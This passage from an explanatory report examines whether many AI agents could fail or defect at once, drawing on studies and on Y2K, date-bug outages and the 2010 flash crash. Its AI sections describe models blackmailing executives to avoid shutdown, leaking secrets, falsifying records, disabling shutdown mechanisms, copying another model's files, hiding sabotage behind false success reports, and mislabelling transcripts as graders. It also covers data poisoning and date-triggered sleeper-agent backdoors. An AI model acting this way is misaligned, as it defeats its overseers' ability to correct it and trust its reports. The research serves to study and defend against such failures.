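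*When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026), a follow-up study, gave eight deployed models corrupted records to repair. In one condition, all eight received the same corrupted version of a record, and in the other, each received a version drawn at random from the same pool. The average failure rate hardly changed, from 59.2% to 59.9%, but the number of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 77 to 117 out of 1,677. An operator watching only average performance would have missed this change. The result needs repeating because the study did not meet its own criteria for confirmation. Its analysis weighted the tasks differently from the plan and left out a planned check.

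None of this research measures when failures happen. Two models' wrong answers to a question count as a shared error whether they came in the same second or a month apart. Test answers also have no consequences, whereas an agent that wrongly orders a generator to shut down may see the result and reverse the order, be blocked by a spending or safety limit, or repeat the mistake a thousand times before anyone notices. Tieman and Markou leave the study of tool-using agents to future work. For now, a correlation of 0.56 between test errors can't be used as β in the beta-factor model, because β depends on how often systems fail together during the same hours of operation.

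## Experiments on shared misbehaviour and hidden triggers

Researchers study deliberate misconduct by giving models simulated jobs with access to tools such as an email account or a server. These simulations resemble defection more closely than multiple-choice tests do, but researchers usually have to write a scenario that provokes the misconduct.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email and let them act without approval. In one scenario, described by the technology news site VentureBeat, Anthropic's model Claude learned that the company would shut it down at 5 p.m. and that an executive was having an affair. Claude warned the executive in writing that the board and others would receive details of the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

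Other companies' models behaved similarly. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, according to Fortune (2025). If agents built on these five models all faced this situation at the same time, and each acted independently at its measured rate, all five would resort to blackmail about 47% of the time.

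The researchers varied the scenario to find out what led to the harmful acts. VentureBeat reports that either a threat to replace the model or a conflict over goals was enough on its own. Some models chose blackmail even when the replacement would have had the same objectives. In another scenario, set at a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs. Direct orders not to endanger people or exploit their private affairs reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

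One objection is that the setting was contrived. It combined an affair with a deadline a few hours away, as a thriller might, and models that learned from similar fiction may all continue the story in a similar way. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, told VentureBeat that permission barriers stop most current systems from taking such actions. The team had seen no case of this misbehaviour in real use.

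In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticise research on AI "scheming" more generally. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace studied hours of video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think the risk of scheming deserves serious attention, but they want fewer anecdotes, better control conditions and less talk of what models "want".

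If the scenario prompts blackmail, as the comparison with Nim suggests it might, the 16 models that received it aren't 16 independent pieces of evidence about how models behave at work. Their agreement is still relevant to simultaneous failure, because a real crisis could also put the same pressure on many models at once. How relevant it is depends on whether real events would exert anything like the pressure in the experiment.

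Later results suggest that models usually wouldn't resort to blackmail or sabotage. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind researchers traced much of the earlier blackmail and sabotage to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal. The risk fell almost to nothing without such language, which businesses hardly ever use in their prompts. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios on models from several developers, the models mostly refused. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder scenarios that are less widely known.

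It is unclear how much of this improvement would hold outside a test. In the 2025 study, Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, because the researchers didn't assign Claude's conclusion at random. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which suppressing a newer Claude model's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. That is far below the 55.1% in the 2025 study, but it means that a rate of 0% in a test can understate the risk.

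### Newer models misbehave in different ways

Lynch and colleagues also wrote new scenarios for models from six developers. In one, a research agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states, and its managers have told it to carry on. In another, the founder of a failing company wants an agent to tidy the accounts, which show a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, an agent works for an AI company that seems to be publishing a misleading safety result. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which one model from each developer misbehaved.

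| Model | Changed or blocked the experiment without permission | Falsified company records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 17 | 0 |

Gemini and Grok nearly swap places between the first two scenarios. The calculation that gave 47% for the five models in 2025 gives less than 1% for these six in every column. Most models that interfered with the experiment also told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main exception and hid its interference in 11 runs. In one, it supplied a file of zeros so that the experiment would change nothing, then reported that everything had gone well.

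An agent that falsifies records by deleting the founder's payment is obeying its user rather than defecting. This could still do damage if thousands of dishonest users asked for the same thing.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers. Twenty runs is a small sample, and they developed the scenarios by repeatedly trying them on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another developer's model might have done worse in a scenario better tailored to it. Gemini's output also mentioned the possibility of being in a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the first scenario, more often than any other model's.

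Low rates of misbehaviour are also less reassuring when there are many copies of a model. If six developers each had 1,000 agents facing the same situation, and each agent had a 5% chance of misbehaving, about 50 agents from each developer would misbehave. Whether that is enough to matter depends on what those agents control.

### When models protect other models

Some experiments have tested whether a model will break its instructions for the sake of another model. Kahn describes a fictional company in which a "critic" model grades a second model or manages the files that contain it. If the critic does its job faithfully, the second model will be shut down. Nobody tells the critic to prevent this, and Dawn Song, who led the research, said that the prompts didn't stress the importance of any goal. The conference version, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, covers eight models from American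 and Chinese developers, all of which protected the other model at least some of the time.

Some models protected a failing model by raising its score above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when its records showed good past dealings with the other model, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's files to another server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. Protection was weaker but still present when the records showed that the other model had been uncooperative.

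Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro, as the critic, also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when another model was present, in 31% of trials compared with 1%. Song's team doesn't know why. The models may have been playing a role, copying patterns in their training data or overgeneralising lessons about avoiding harm, and the researchers don't rule out a real preference for preserving models.

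This weakens one of the safeguards against a joint revolt, though it isn't one itself, since only the critic acts. Paying AI systems to inform on one another will be less effective if they tend to shield each other without being asked, and a company that uses one agent to supervise another may get inflated reports.

Lynch and colleagues found a related problem in models that grade other models. They collected 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". They then told the graders that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence and left the transcripts unchanged, the rate fell to 16.7%.

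Graders from other developers were much more accurate. After the same warning, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 1.1% of the time. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, although the model then often declined to give any label. Some Claude models still gave wrong labels when they had an explicit option to abstain.

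So a Claude model that checks another Claude model may fail for the same reason. Using a checker from a different developer seems to help more here than in the tests of factual errors, where mixing model families made little difference. But the transcripts concerned AI welfare and mass surveillance, subjects on which Claude models often take a moral stand. Other developers' models may have their own sensitive subjects that nobody has looked for.

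### Could one source plant the same fault in many models?

In the experiments described so far, the models reacted to a situation with tendencies their training gave them. A more direct common cause would be a hidden fault that someone deliberately put into several models. One way to do this is data poisoning, which means inserting harmful examples into training data. It can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

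Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

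The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An earlier study had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text, which for this model would take about 600 times as much poisoned text.

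If a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, the same documents could in principle affect every developer whose web data included them, and larger training sets wouldn't weaken their effect. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoning.

This result is far from demonstrating a fault in a product that people use. Producing gibberish is simple, and a model may need more data to learn to misuse tools in a particular situation. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In an experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The documents would also have to get through each company's data filters.

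Researchers also disagree about whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered in fine-tuning too, when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a different attack, in which the percentage mattered. The attack made models fonder of Catholicism whenever a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. It worked across different models, and strong defences had little effect on it, but attempts to produce the reverse link, from Catholicism to Reagan, failed. If percentages matter for most attacks, large clean datasets give protection, and a single source would have more trouble reaching many developers. The two studies used different methods and behaviours, so both could be right.

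Screening the training data is the natural defence, but a screener can't always tell from the subject of the data what harm it will do. "Emergent misalignment" is bad behaviour that spreads well beyond what the training covered. In the original example, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) extended this finding to other kinds of training.

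A shared fault can lie outside the models. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that hidden instructions could sit in a plug-in, start-up file or memory that many agents share. A company that suspected its model and switched to a competitor's model would then keep the fault. One person could also plant such an instruction and a stranger could trigger it months later.

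Matsuoka adds that the damage depends on what an agent has permission to do. A poisoned chatbot can write something harmful, but it can't delete a company's backups without access to them. In the freight example, a backdoor would be less dangerous in agents that only quote prices than in agents that can also cancel appointments.

### Dates and events as triggers

A date can trigger a hidden fault in many systems at once without anyone sending a message, as date bugs in ordinary software have shown.

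The best-known experiment on date triggers in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour survived three kinds of standard safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were.

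The models in this experiment got the year from their instructions. A language model has no clock, so a date trigger would work only on agents whose software gives them the date or whose work reveals it. Many business agents would have the date, because tasks such as booking a lorry are hard to do without it.

A trigger can also be news of events that happened after a model's training data ends. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Sara Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw such headlines. A model like this could behave well in tests that used old news, then misbehave once it saw current news. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors more easily than ones triggered by simple phrases, though the difference was smaller for the larger model they tested. A model has to infer from its general knowledge that a headline is new, which may be harder to learn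 firmly than recognising a fixed phrase.

Headlines would be a less exact trigger than a date. Two agents might read the same story hours apart, and one might already know enough about the subject not to treat it as new. Failures hours apart could still count as simultaneous if people needed a day to find the first fault.

*Sleeper Agents* found that hidden behaviours were hard to remove, but later research has had more success detecting them. A few months after that study, researchers at Anthropic reported that simple probes, which read patterns in a model's internal activity, could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. In 2026 they introduced a method that trains models to report behaviours learned during fine-tuning, and it worked on models that had been fine-tuned in very different ways. They also released a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours so that others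 could compare methods for finding such behaviours.

Auditors can also catch some saboteurs before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditing agent examine five models. The pair identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the result is only weak evidence about whether an audit would find a fault that lies dormant until a certain date.

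In all this work, researchers planted the behaviours themselves. A real auditor wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

### Choosing alike without communicating

Already misaligned models might act together without a planted trigger if each could guess what the others would do. The nearest experiments are harmless games in which players try to make the same choice without talking. Two people picking numbers from 1 to 100 at random would match once in 100 tries on average, but people do much better because they favour numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 and 100.

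*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games of this sort. The main comparison used seven openly available models and 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When told to match an unseen partner, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. They had particular trouble when the natural choice depended on culture or on common sense about numbers.

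Models from the same family agreed more often than mixed groups. Extra reasoning didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled it.

The models' advantage was therefore largest when they weren't trying to coordinate. It seems to come more from the similarity between models' answers, described in the previous section, than from skill at predicting a partner. Agreeing on an answer is much easier than agreeing on a moment to defect. Players in these games choose from a short list of options and lose only a point if they fail to match, whereas a system that defects alone may lose everything.

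### What no experiment has shown

No published experiment has shown independently trained, deployed models defecting together without researchers setting them up to do it. The blackmail study tested each model alone, so it measured how often each would misbehave in a given situation but not whether one would wait for another to act. In the poisoning and sleeper-agent experiments, researchers planted the fault themselves. Matsuoka's search found no public case up to August 2026 in which a trigger had activated a dormant fault in AI agents and caused large-scale destruction, although separate incidents and experiments had shown most of the individual steps.

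Lynch and colleagues want researchers to agree on fixed scenarios that don't favour any developer's models. To measure simultaneous defection, researchers would also have to place agents from several developers in the same simulated economy, expose them to the same event, and record when each one turned against its operator.

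## The year 2000 problem and other failures set off by a date

Ordinary software went through something like that experiment on 1 January 2000, though nobody has run it on AI agents. Computers at unrelated organisations all went through the same change of date, and a great many of them had the same fault.

The affected programs stored a year as its last two digits, so 1999 was 99 and 2000 was 00. Sorting, comparing or subtracting dates gave wrong answers whenever the earlier date fell in the 1900s and the later one in the 2000s. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) recounts an early case from 1992, when Mary Bandar of Winona in the United States was invited to join a class of four-year-olds. She was 104, but the computer had stored her year of birth as 88.

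### How unconnected organisations came to share a fault

In the 1960s computer storage was very expensive, and much data was stored on punched cards that held 80 characters each. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that he had written programs that left the "19" out of years, and had been proud of the space this saved. He said it never occurred to him that the programs would last more than a few years. Storage became cheaper, but people interviewed in Columbia Engineering's *Y2K oral history* recall that many early databases copied the layout of the cards.

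Programmers who had never met followed the same convention for the same sensible reason, and later programmers kept to it so that new systems could read old data. The fault could therefore appear in many organisations without spreading between them. Backup systems could have the same fault. Thomas quotes a 1999 warning that a factory's backup controller would usually have a similar design to the main one and would fail with it.

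The date could set off failures without any communication between machines, because each machine had its own clock or received dates in its data. The failures did not all come at once, however, because they depended on the year a program was working with, which could be well ahead of the calendar. Card terminals in British shops checked dates four working days ahead, so they began rejecting cards in the last days of December 1999. Other programs had failed years earlier, when they first processed an expiry date in 2000, and accounting systems often reached the 2000 financial year during 1999. The consultancy Gartner expected only part of the failures to come at the turn of the year, with some as late as 2003.

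Even a short gap between failures can give operators time to prevent the next one. On the last day of 1996, a leap year, a control program at an aluminium plant subtracted its count of days, 366, from 366 and got zero. The program could only handle a positive result, so it shut the plant down and damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the failure in time to override the program by hand, which saved millions of dollars.

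### What the repairs cost and what failed anyway

Estimates of the cost vary widely. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a Commerce Department figure of about $100 billion for American government and business. It also gives two worldwide estimates, $320 billion from a research firm and $500 billion from a journalist. Thomas puts the total between $300 billion and $500 billion but adds that the evidence for it is poor.

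The committee knew of hundreds of failures after 1 January. People had corrected most of them quickly, and none had caused serious disruption. The committee also thought that no one would ever know the full extent of the failures, because companies and governments had no reason to report their problems. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described many there.

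The same kind of fault had very different effects in different programs. Eight hundred slot machines in Delaware shut down. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. Wind-shear warning systems at six American airports stopped with an error message, and technicians had restarted them all in just over two hours. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a botched year 2000 repair.

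The worst case on Thomas's list went unnoticed for much longer. A computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, so more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Nobody found the fault until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusually high number of babies had the condition.

There is little sign of cascades. The committee's list includes cascading failures in transmission lines in Pakistan, but the committee could not verify every incident or confirm that the date had caused it. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations with World Bank money, reported that operators of critical infrastructure had dealt with their problems without interrupting service. Thomas thinks systems depended on one another less tightly than people had feared.

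### Successful repair or exaggerated threat?

Thomas, the committee and the Center all believe that the repairs prevented a disaster. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money was wasted and that, for all but a few critical systems, it would have been better to "fix on failure", meaning to wait and repair whatever broke. Both sides had a stake in the answer. Thomas had led Deloitte's international year 2000 business, the committee and the Center were judging their own work, and Quiggin had called the threat overblown in 1999.

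The best evidence that the repairs were needed comes from tests on unrepaired systems. In 1998 a Swedish utility set the clocks in a nuclear reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at an assembly plant in 1997 and found that the security system would let nobody in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. These cases are memorable, but results at the food company Kraft were more typical. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, and the percentages it reported imply that about three had a date problem. But it treated every one of them as critical, because a faulty controller would have meant stopping a production line.

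Forecasters did greatly exaggerate the threat from embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps. In late 1998 they expected 2–3% of these chips to fail, but a year later, analysis of test results put the figure at 0.001%. The gloomiest predictions had relied on these chips because they were everywhere and hard to replace. Quiggin points out that a device that loses its date whenever someone changes the battery can hardly depend on the date for anything vital. The Center adds that a "failure" in such equipment often meant a wrong entry in a management report and no loss of service.

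The Center concedes that countries which started repairs late had no noticeably worse results, and this is evidence against repair as the explanation for the quiet outcome. Quiggin's main example is Italy, where the official year 2000 committee first met in February 1999 and effort went only into critical systems. British advisers told travellers to stay away, but Italy's recorded problems were modest: failed computers in the Naples and Venice courthouses, a court in Bari that lost its 1999 data, faults in 20 small town governments and some billing errors at the telephone company.

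This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks all the money was well spent, but Italy had made some preparations. According to figures quoted by Thomas, it spent about $2.5 billion in 1999 alone, or $97 for each telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. (The Center used telephones as a rough stand-in for the number of computers.) Late starters also got more for their money, because automated tools cut the cost of repairs from one or two dollars per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies by the end. Many countries simply set their clocks back, or had staff ready to run things by hand.

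Bulgaria is harder for defenders of the repairs to explain, since it spent only $2 by the same measure. The committee's list has just one entry for it, some internet servers that were unavailable shortly after midnight. Defenders point out that a poor country with fewer computers had less to lose. Quiggin answers that poorer countries should also have had more of the old machines that were supposed to be most at risk.

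Small firms provide a second test, because many of them made no preparations. In one survey before the date, over 70% of companies said they had already had year 2000 faults, and the public never heard about nearly all of these. The Senate committee's list includes malfunctions at more than 15% of France's small businesses. Faults were therefore common in small firms, which coped by fixing them when they appeared. Quiggin seems to be right on the narrow question of what a small firm should have done.

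The success of the few who waited is weak evidence that everyone could have waited. A small firm that fixed its payroll program in January 2000 had working telephones, electricity and banks, and could get corrected software from a supplier that had done the work in advance. Repairs also take longer when many firms need them at once. If five technicians serve 100 firms and each can repair two systems a day, ten firms that fail together are all working again after a day, but 100 take ten days.

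Quiggin also argues from timing. If 35% of failures were due in 1999, as Gartner estimated, and nobody reported a failure in a critical system that year, the best estimate for 2000 was zero even without more repairs. This claims too much, because if the true average for 1999 had been three critical failures, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. Gartner's estimate would then imply between five and six more to come, though that is far from the end of civilisation.

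The most reasonable reading is that the fault was real and widespread, that repairs to financial and other central systems prevented much harm, and that much of the checking of individual devices was unnecessary. Nobody can say how much harm the repairs prevented, because almost everywhere with many central systems gave them at least some attention, leaving few untouched systems for comparison. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin's *Y2K* finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that there is almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question.

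### Date failures that caught operators unprepared

A date that nobody was watching provides a cleaner test. At 4.30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a security certificate expired inside network software made by the Swedish company Ericsson. Such a certificate lets one piece of software prove its identity to another until a fixed date. This one was written into the program, where customers couldn't see it. Mobile data failed across the network of the British operator O2, which had 25 million direct customers. Nine minutes after the certificate expired, the Japanese operator SoftBank detected the same malfunction.

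SoftBank's *Apology for mobile communication service troubles* (2018) explains that all of its Ericsson packet switches failed, in both Tokyo and Osaka, so having two centres did not help. Ericsson told SoftBank that carriers in 11 countries had failed at the same time. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) traced the fault to two versions of the software.

SoftBank recovered in under four and a half hours by going back to an older version. O2 took about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network. *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the British regulator Ofcom, cleared O2 of blame. O2's testing was sound, but the company did not know the certificate was there, and Ofcom did not think any further precaution would have been feasible.

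| Failure | Latent fault | Trigger | Who was hit | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile networks, 2018 | Hidden certificate in two versions of Ericsson's software | Expiry on 6 December | Carriers across 11 countries (total number not given) | About 4½ hours at SoftBank, almost 23 at O2 |
| New Zealand fuel pumps, 2024 | Date error from a recent software upgrade | 29 February | At least five fuel brands, with one supplier serving about 1,200 sites | About 14 hours |
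| New York City's wireless network, 2019 | Equipment that couldn't handle the GPS week counter starting again | Counter reset on 6 April | One network, used by about 10 city agencies | 11 days |

The fuel pump failure began with one supplier, Invenco, whose payment software runs at 80–90% of New Zealand's petrol stations. The software had worked through every leap day for 15 years. RNZ's *Finding issue behind petrol station leap day glitch took some 'head scratching'* (2024) reports that a recent upgrade had introduced the error. The Waikato Herald lists Allied Petroleum, Gull, Z and Waitomo among the companies with problems, along with BP's truck stops. These competitors had all bought software with the same fault. Drivers could still fill up wherever there was a cashier, which kept the nationwide failure from becoming an emergency.

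The GPS failure, unlike the other two, came after plenty of warning. GPS satellites broadcast a week number that runs from 0 to 1,023 and restarts about every 19.6 years. A receiver that isn't ready for the restart may set its date back nearly 20 years. *GPS Week Number Rollover Apr 6/7* (2019), a mailing-list post, quotes a press account saying that businesses and agencies around the world mostly updated their equipment in time. New York's city network still went down, disabling police licence-plate readers and the programming of traffic lights. The City of New York's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019) describes this as the first network-wide interruption in ten years of full operation. GPS World's *Fallout from GPS rollover includes NOAA stations, Samsung phones* also mentions trouble with Australian weather balloons and Boeing aircraft.

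All three cases are evidence that date faults can cause harm if left unfixed, though none caused a lasting collapse. In the Ericsson case, the failures began within minutes of each other and the quickest known repair took hours, so they were simultaneous in the sense used here.

### The year 2038

The next widely shared date fault is expected on 19 January 2038. Many computer systems descended from Unix, an operating system from around 1970, count time in seconds from the start of 1970. Older ones store the count in 32 binary digits, with one reserved for the sign, so the largest number they can hold is 2,147,483,647. They will reach it at 03:14:07 Universal Time that day. One second later the count will become negative, and unrepaired systems will give the date as December 1901.

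In 2000 the Senate committee did not expect pervasive trouble in 2038. It reasoned that the year 2000 problem came from a habit shared by programmers everywhere, whereas the 2038 problem is a limit of particular systems, and that date problems would no longer surprise technical staff. The second reason looks weaker after the failures of 2018 and 2024.

The fix is to store the count in 64 binary digits, which is enough for billions of years. Much of this work was done by 2026. The Linux kernel has supported the longer count on older 32-bit processors since 2020, and Debian, a widely used version of Linux, adopted it for nearly all such processors in its 2025 release. These changes don't help equipment that its owner never updates, or programs and file formats that still store the time in only 32 binary digits.

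Some year 2000 repairs work only until a certain year. A cheap method called windowing left two-digit years in place and made the program read, say, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Such a program goes wrong in 2020, which it reads as 1920. Different companies chose different cut-off years, and Thomas says nobody knows how many of these systems are still running.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

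Preparation for 2000 worked as well as it did partly because everyone knew the date. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, Australia's Treasury said at the time that knowing the date let firms plan how to keep producing until the problem was fixed. A fixed deadline also made it easier to hold people to account. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, gives much of the credit to steady oversight by Congress and coordination across government. If a trigger is something an AI model has learned, there may be no date to plan for, and it would be hard to keep thousands of people on standby for an event that nobody can specify in advance.

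Engineers could also read the code. Once they knew what a two-digit year looked like, they could write tools to search millions of lines for it, which cut the price to pennies. No one can search an AI model's parameters for a trigger in the same way. Testers can, however, adapt Chrysler's method by telling an AI agent that it is 2030 and seeing what it does. This costs very little and might expose a date trigger like the ones researchers have planted. Testers would have to try the right date and recognise the bad behaviour, and the test would miss other kinds of trigger.

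The two-digit year fault had no purpose, so a faulty program failed in a test just as it would have failed when the date changed. A misaligned AI system that could tell tests from real use might pass every test, so a test without failures would be much less reassuring.

AI may be safer in one respect. Separately written programs shared the year 2000 fault because their programmers all followed the same convention, but AI models trained differently may not learn the same trigger. Similarly, hidden traits in number sequences seldom passed between model families. A fault confined to one family would be more like Ericsson's, which affected customers running two versions of one product. The damage would depend on how many organisations had built on the affected model, and perhaps few of them would know which model their suppliers used.

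Recovery would then depend on what people could use instead. When seven of their eight dispatch servers failed, police on the Navajo Nation in the United States still knew how to dispatch officers by hand, and did so until 19 January 2000. SoftBank had an older version of its software that worked. A company with faulty AI agents could go back to last year's model only if the developer still offered it and the flaw didn't come from training that both models shared.

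## Market crashes and outages that spread between automated systems

The year-2000 date failures rarely spread from one organisation to another. Financial markets offer clearer examples of spreading failures, because rival firms' programs react to one another's trades within fractions of a second. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, with no news that could explain it.

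### The stock market crash of May 2010

The standard account of the 2010 flash crash is a joint report by two American regulators, the SEC, which regulates shares, and the CFTC, which regulates futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt on the day of the crash, and offers to buy had become scarce. A mutual fund company then started selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows an index of 500 large American companies.

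The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast automated traders probably bought many of the first contracts and then resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, for example, the program would increase its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if no new buyer had appeared. The program took 20 minutes to sell as many contracts as the company had once sold in more than five hours using partly manual methods.

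| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The mutual fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders sell too, and the futures price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders buy and sell over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic rule stops trading in the futures for five seconds |
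| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the futures price steadies |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares go on falling |
| About 3:00 | Most share prices are back to normal |

The trouble in individual shares had a different cause. Many firms' programs paused automatically after the sudden fall so staff could check whether the prices were real. Some firms then left the market. Others went back to manual trading but could follow only some of their shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few buyers left, some sell orders were filled at placeholder bids, which firms post to satisfy a rule and don't expect anyone to accept. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and recovered to $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

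The Flash Crash could happen without any system malfunctioning. Noll (2010) testified to the US Senate that each exchange had reported its own systems working as designed. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* adds that the firms buying from the mutual fund company generally used similar algorithms, so they tended to push prices in the same direction.

Five years later, American prosecutors partly blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who they said had placed large orders he meant to cancel. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this claim with a record of every order, timed to the millisecond. They estimated that a typical batch of Sarao's orders would move the price by at most about 0.0001%, but the price fell by about 5%. They found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data.

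They also built a simple simulation with two fast traders that follow short-term price movements and a third participant who represents everybody else. When the third participant had an 80% chance of acting at each step, none of 100 simulated markets crashed. At 50%, 53 crashed, and at 10%, 80 did. Adding a modest excess of selling, like the mutual fund company's, raised the number of crashes to 68 at 50% and 92 at 10%. The fast traders' rule was deliberately simplified, so these percentages don't apply to real markets. The simulation does show how two programs can cause a crash when each follows its rule correctly and few others are trading.

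Bart Yueshen, who studied the crash with Albert Menkveld, emphasises an earlier step. Traders normally keep prices in line across exchanges by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that these links between exchanges weakened just before the crash, and that the shares that lost them first also crashed first. He thinks the cause is still unknown. If researchers still disagree after years of studying detailed records, engineers probably shouldn't count on finding the cause of an AI emergency before they have to act.

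### Did the five-second pause end it?

The pause in futures trading came after the price had fallen by 12.75 points, or a little over 1%, in about half a second, according to Duffy (2010). The regulators say the pause gave buyers time to return. CME Group, the futures exchange's owner, pointed out that futures stopped falling at the pause, while the share market, which had no such rule, kept falling steeply. This comparison is useful evidence because the two markets had moved almost together until then, though CME was defending its own product.

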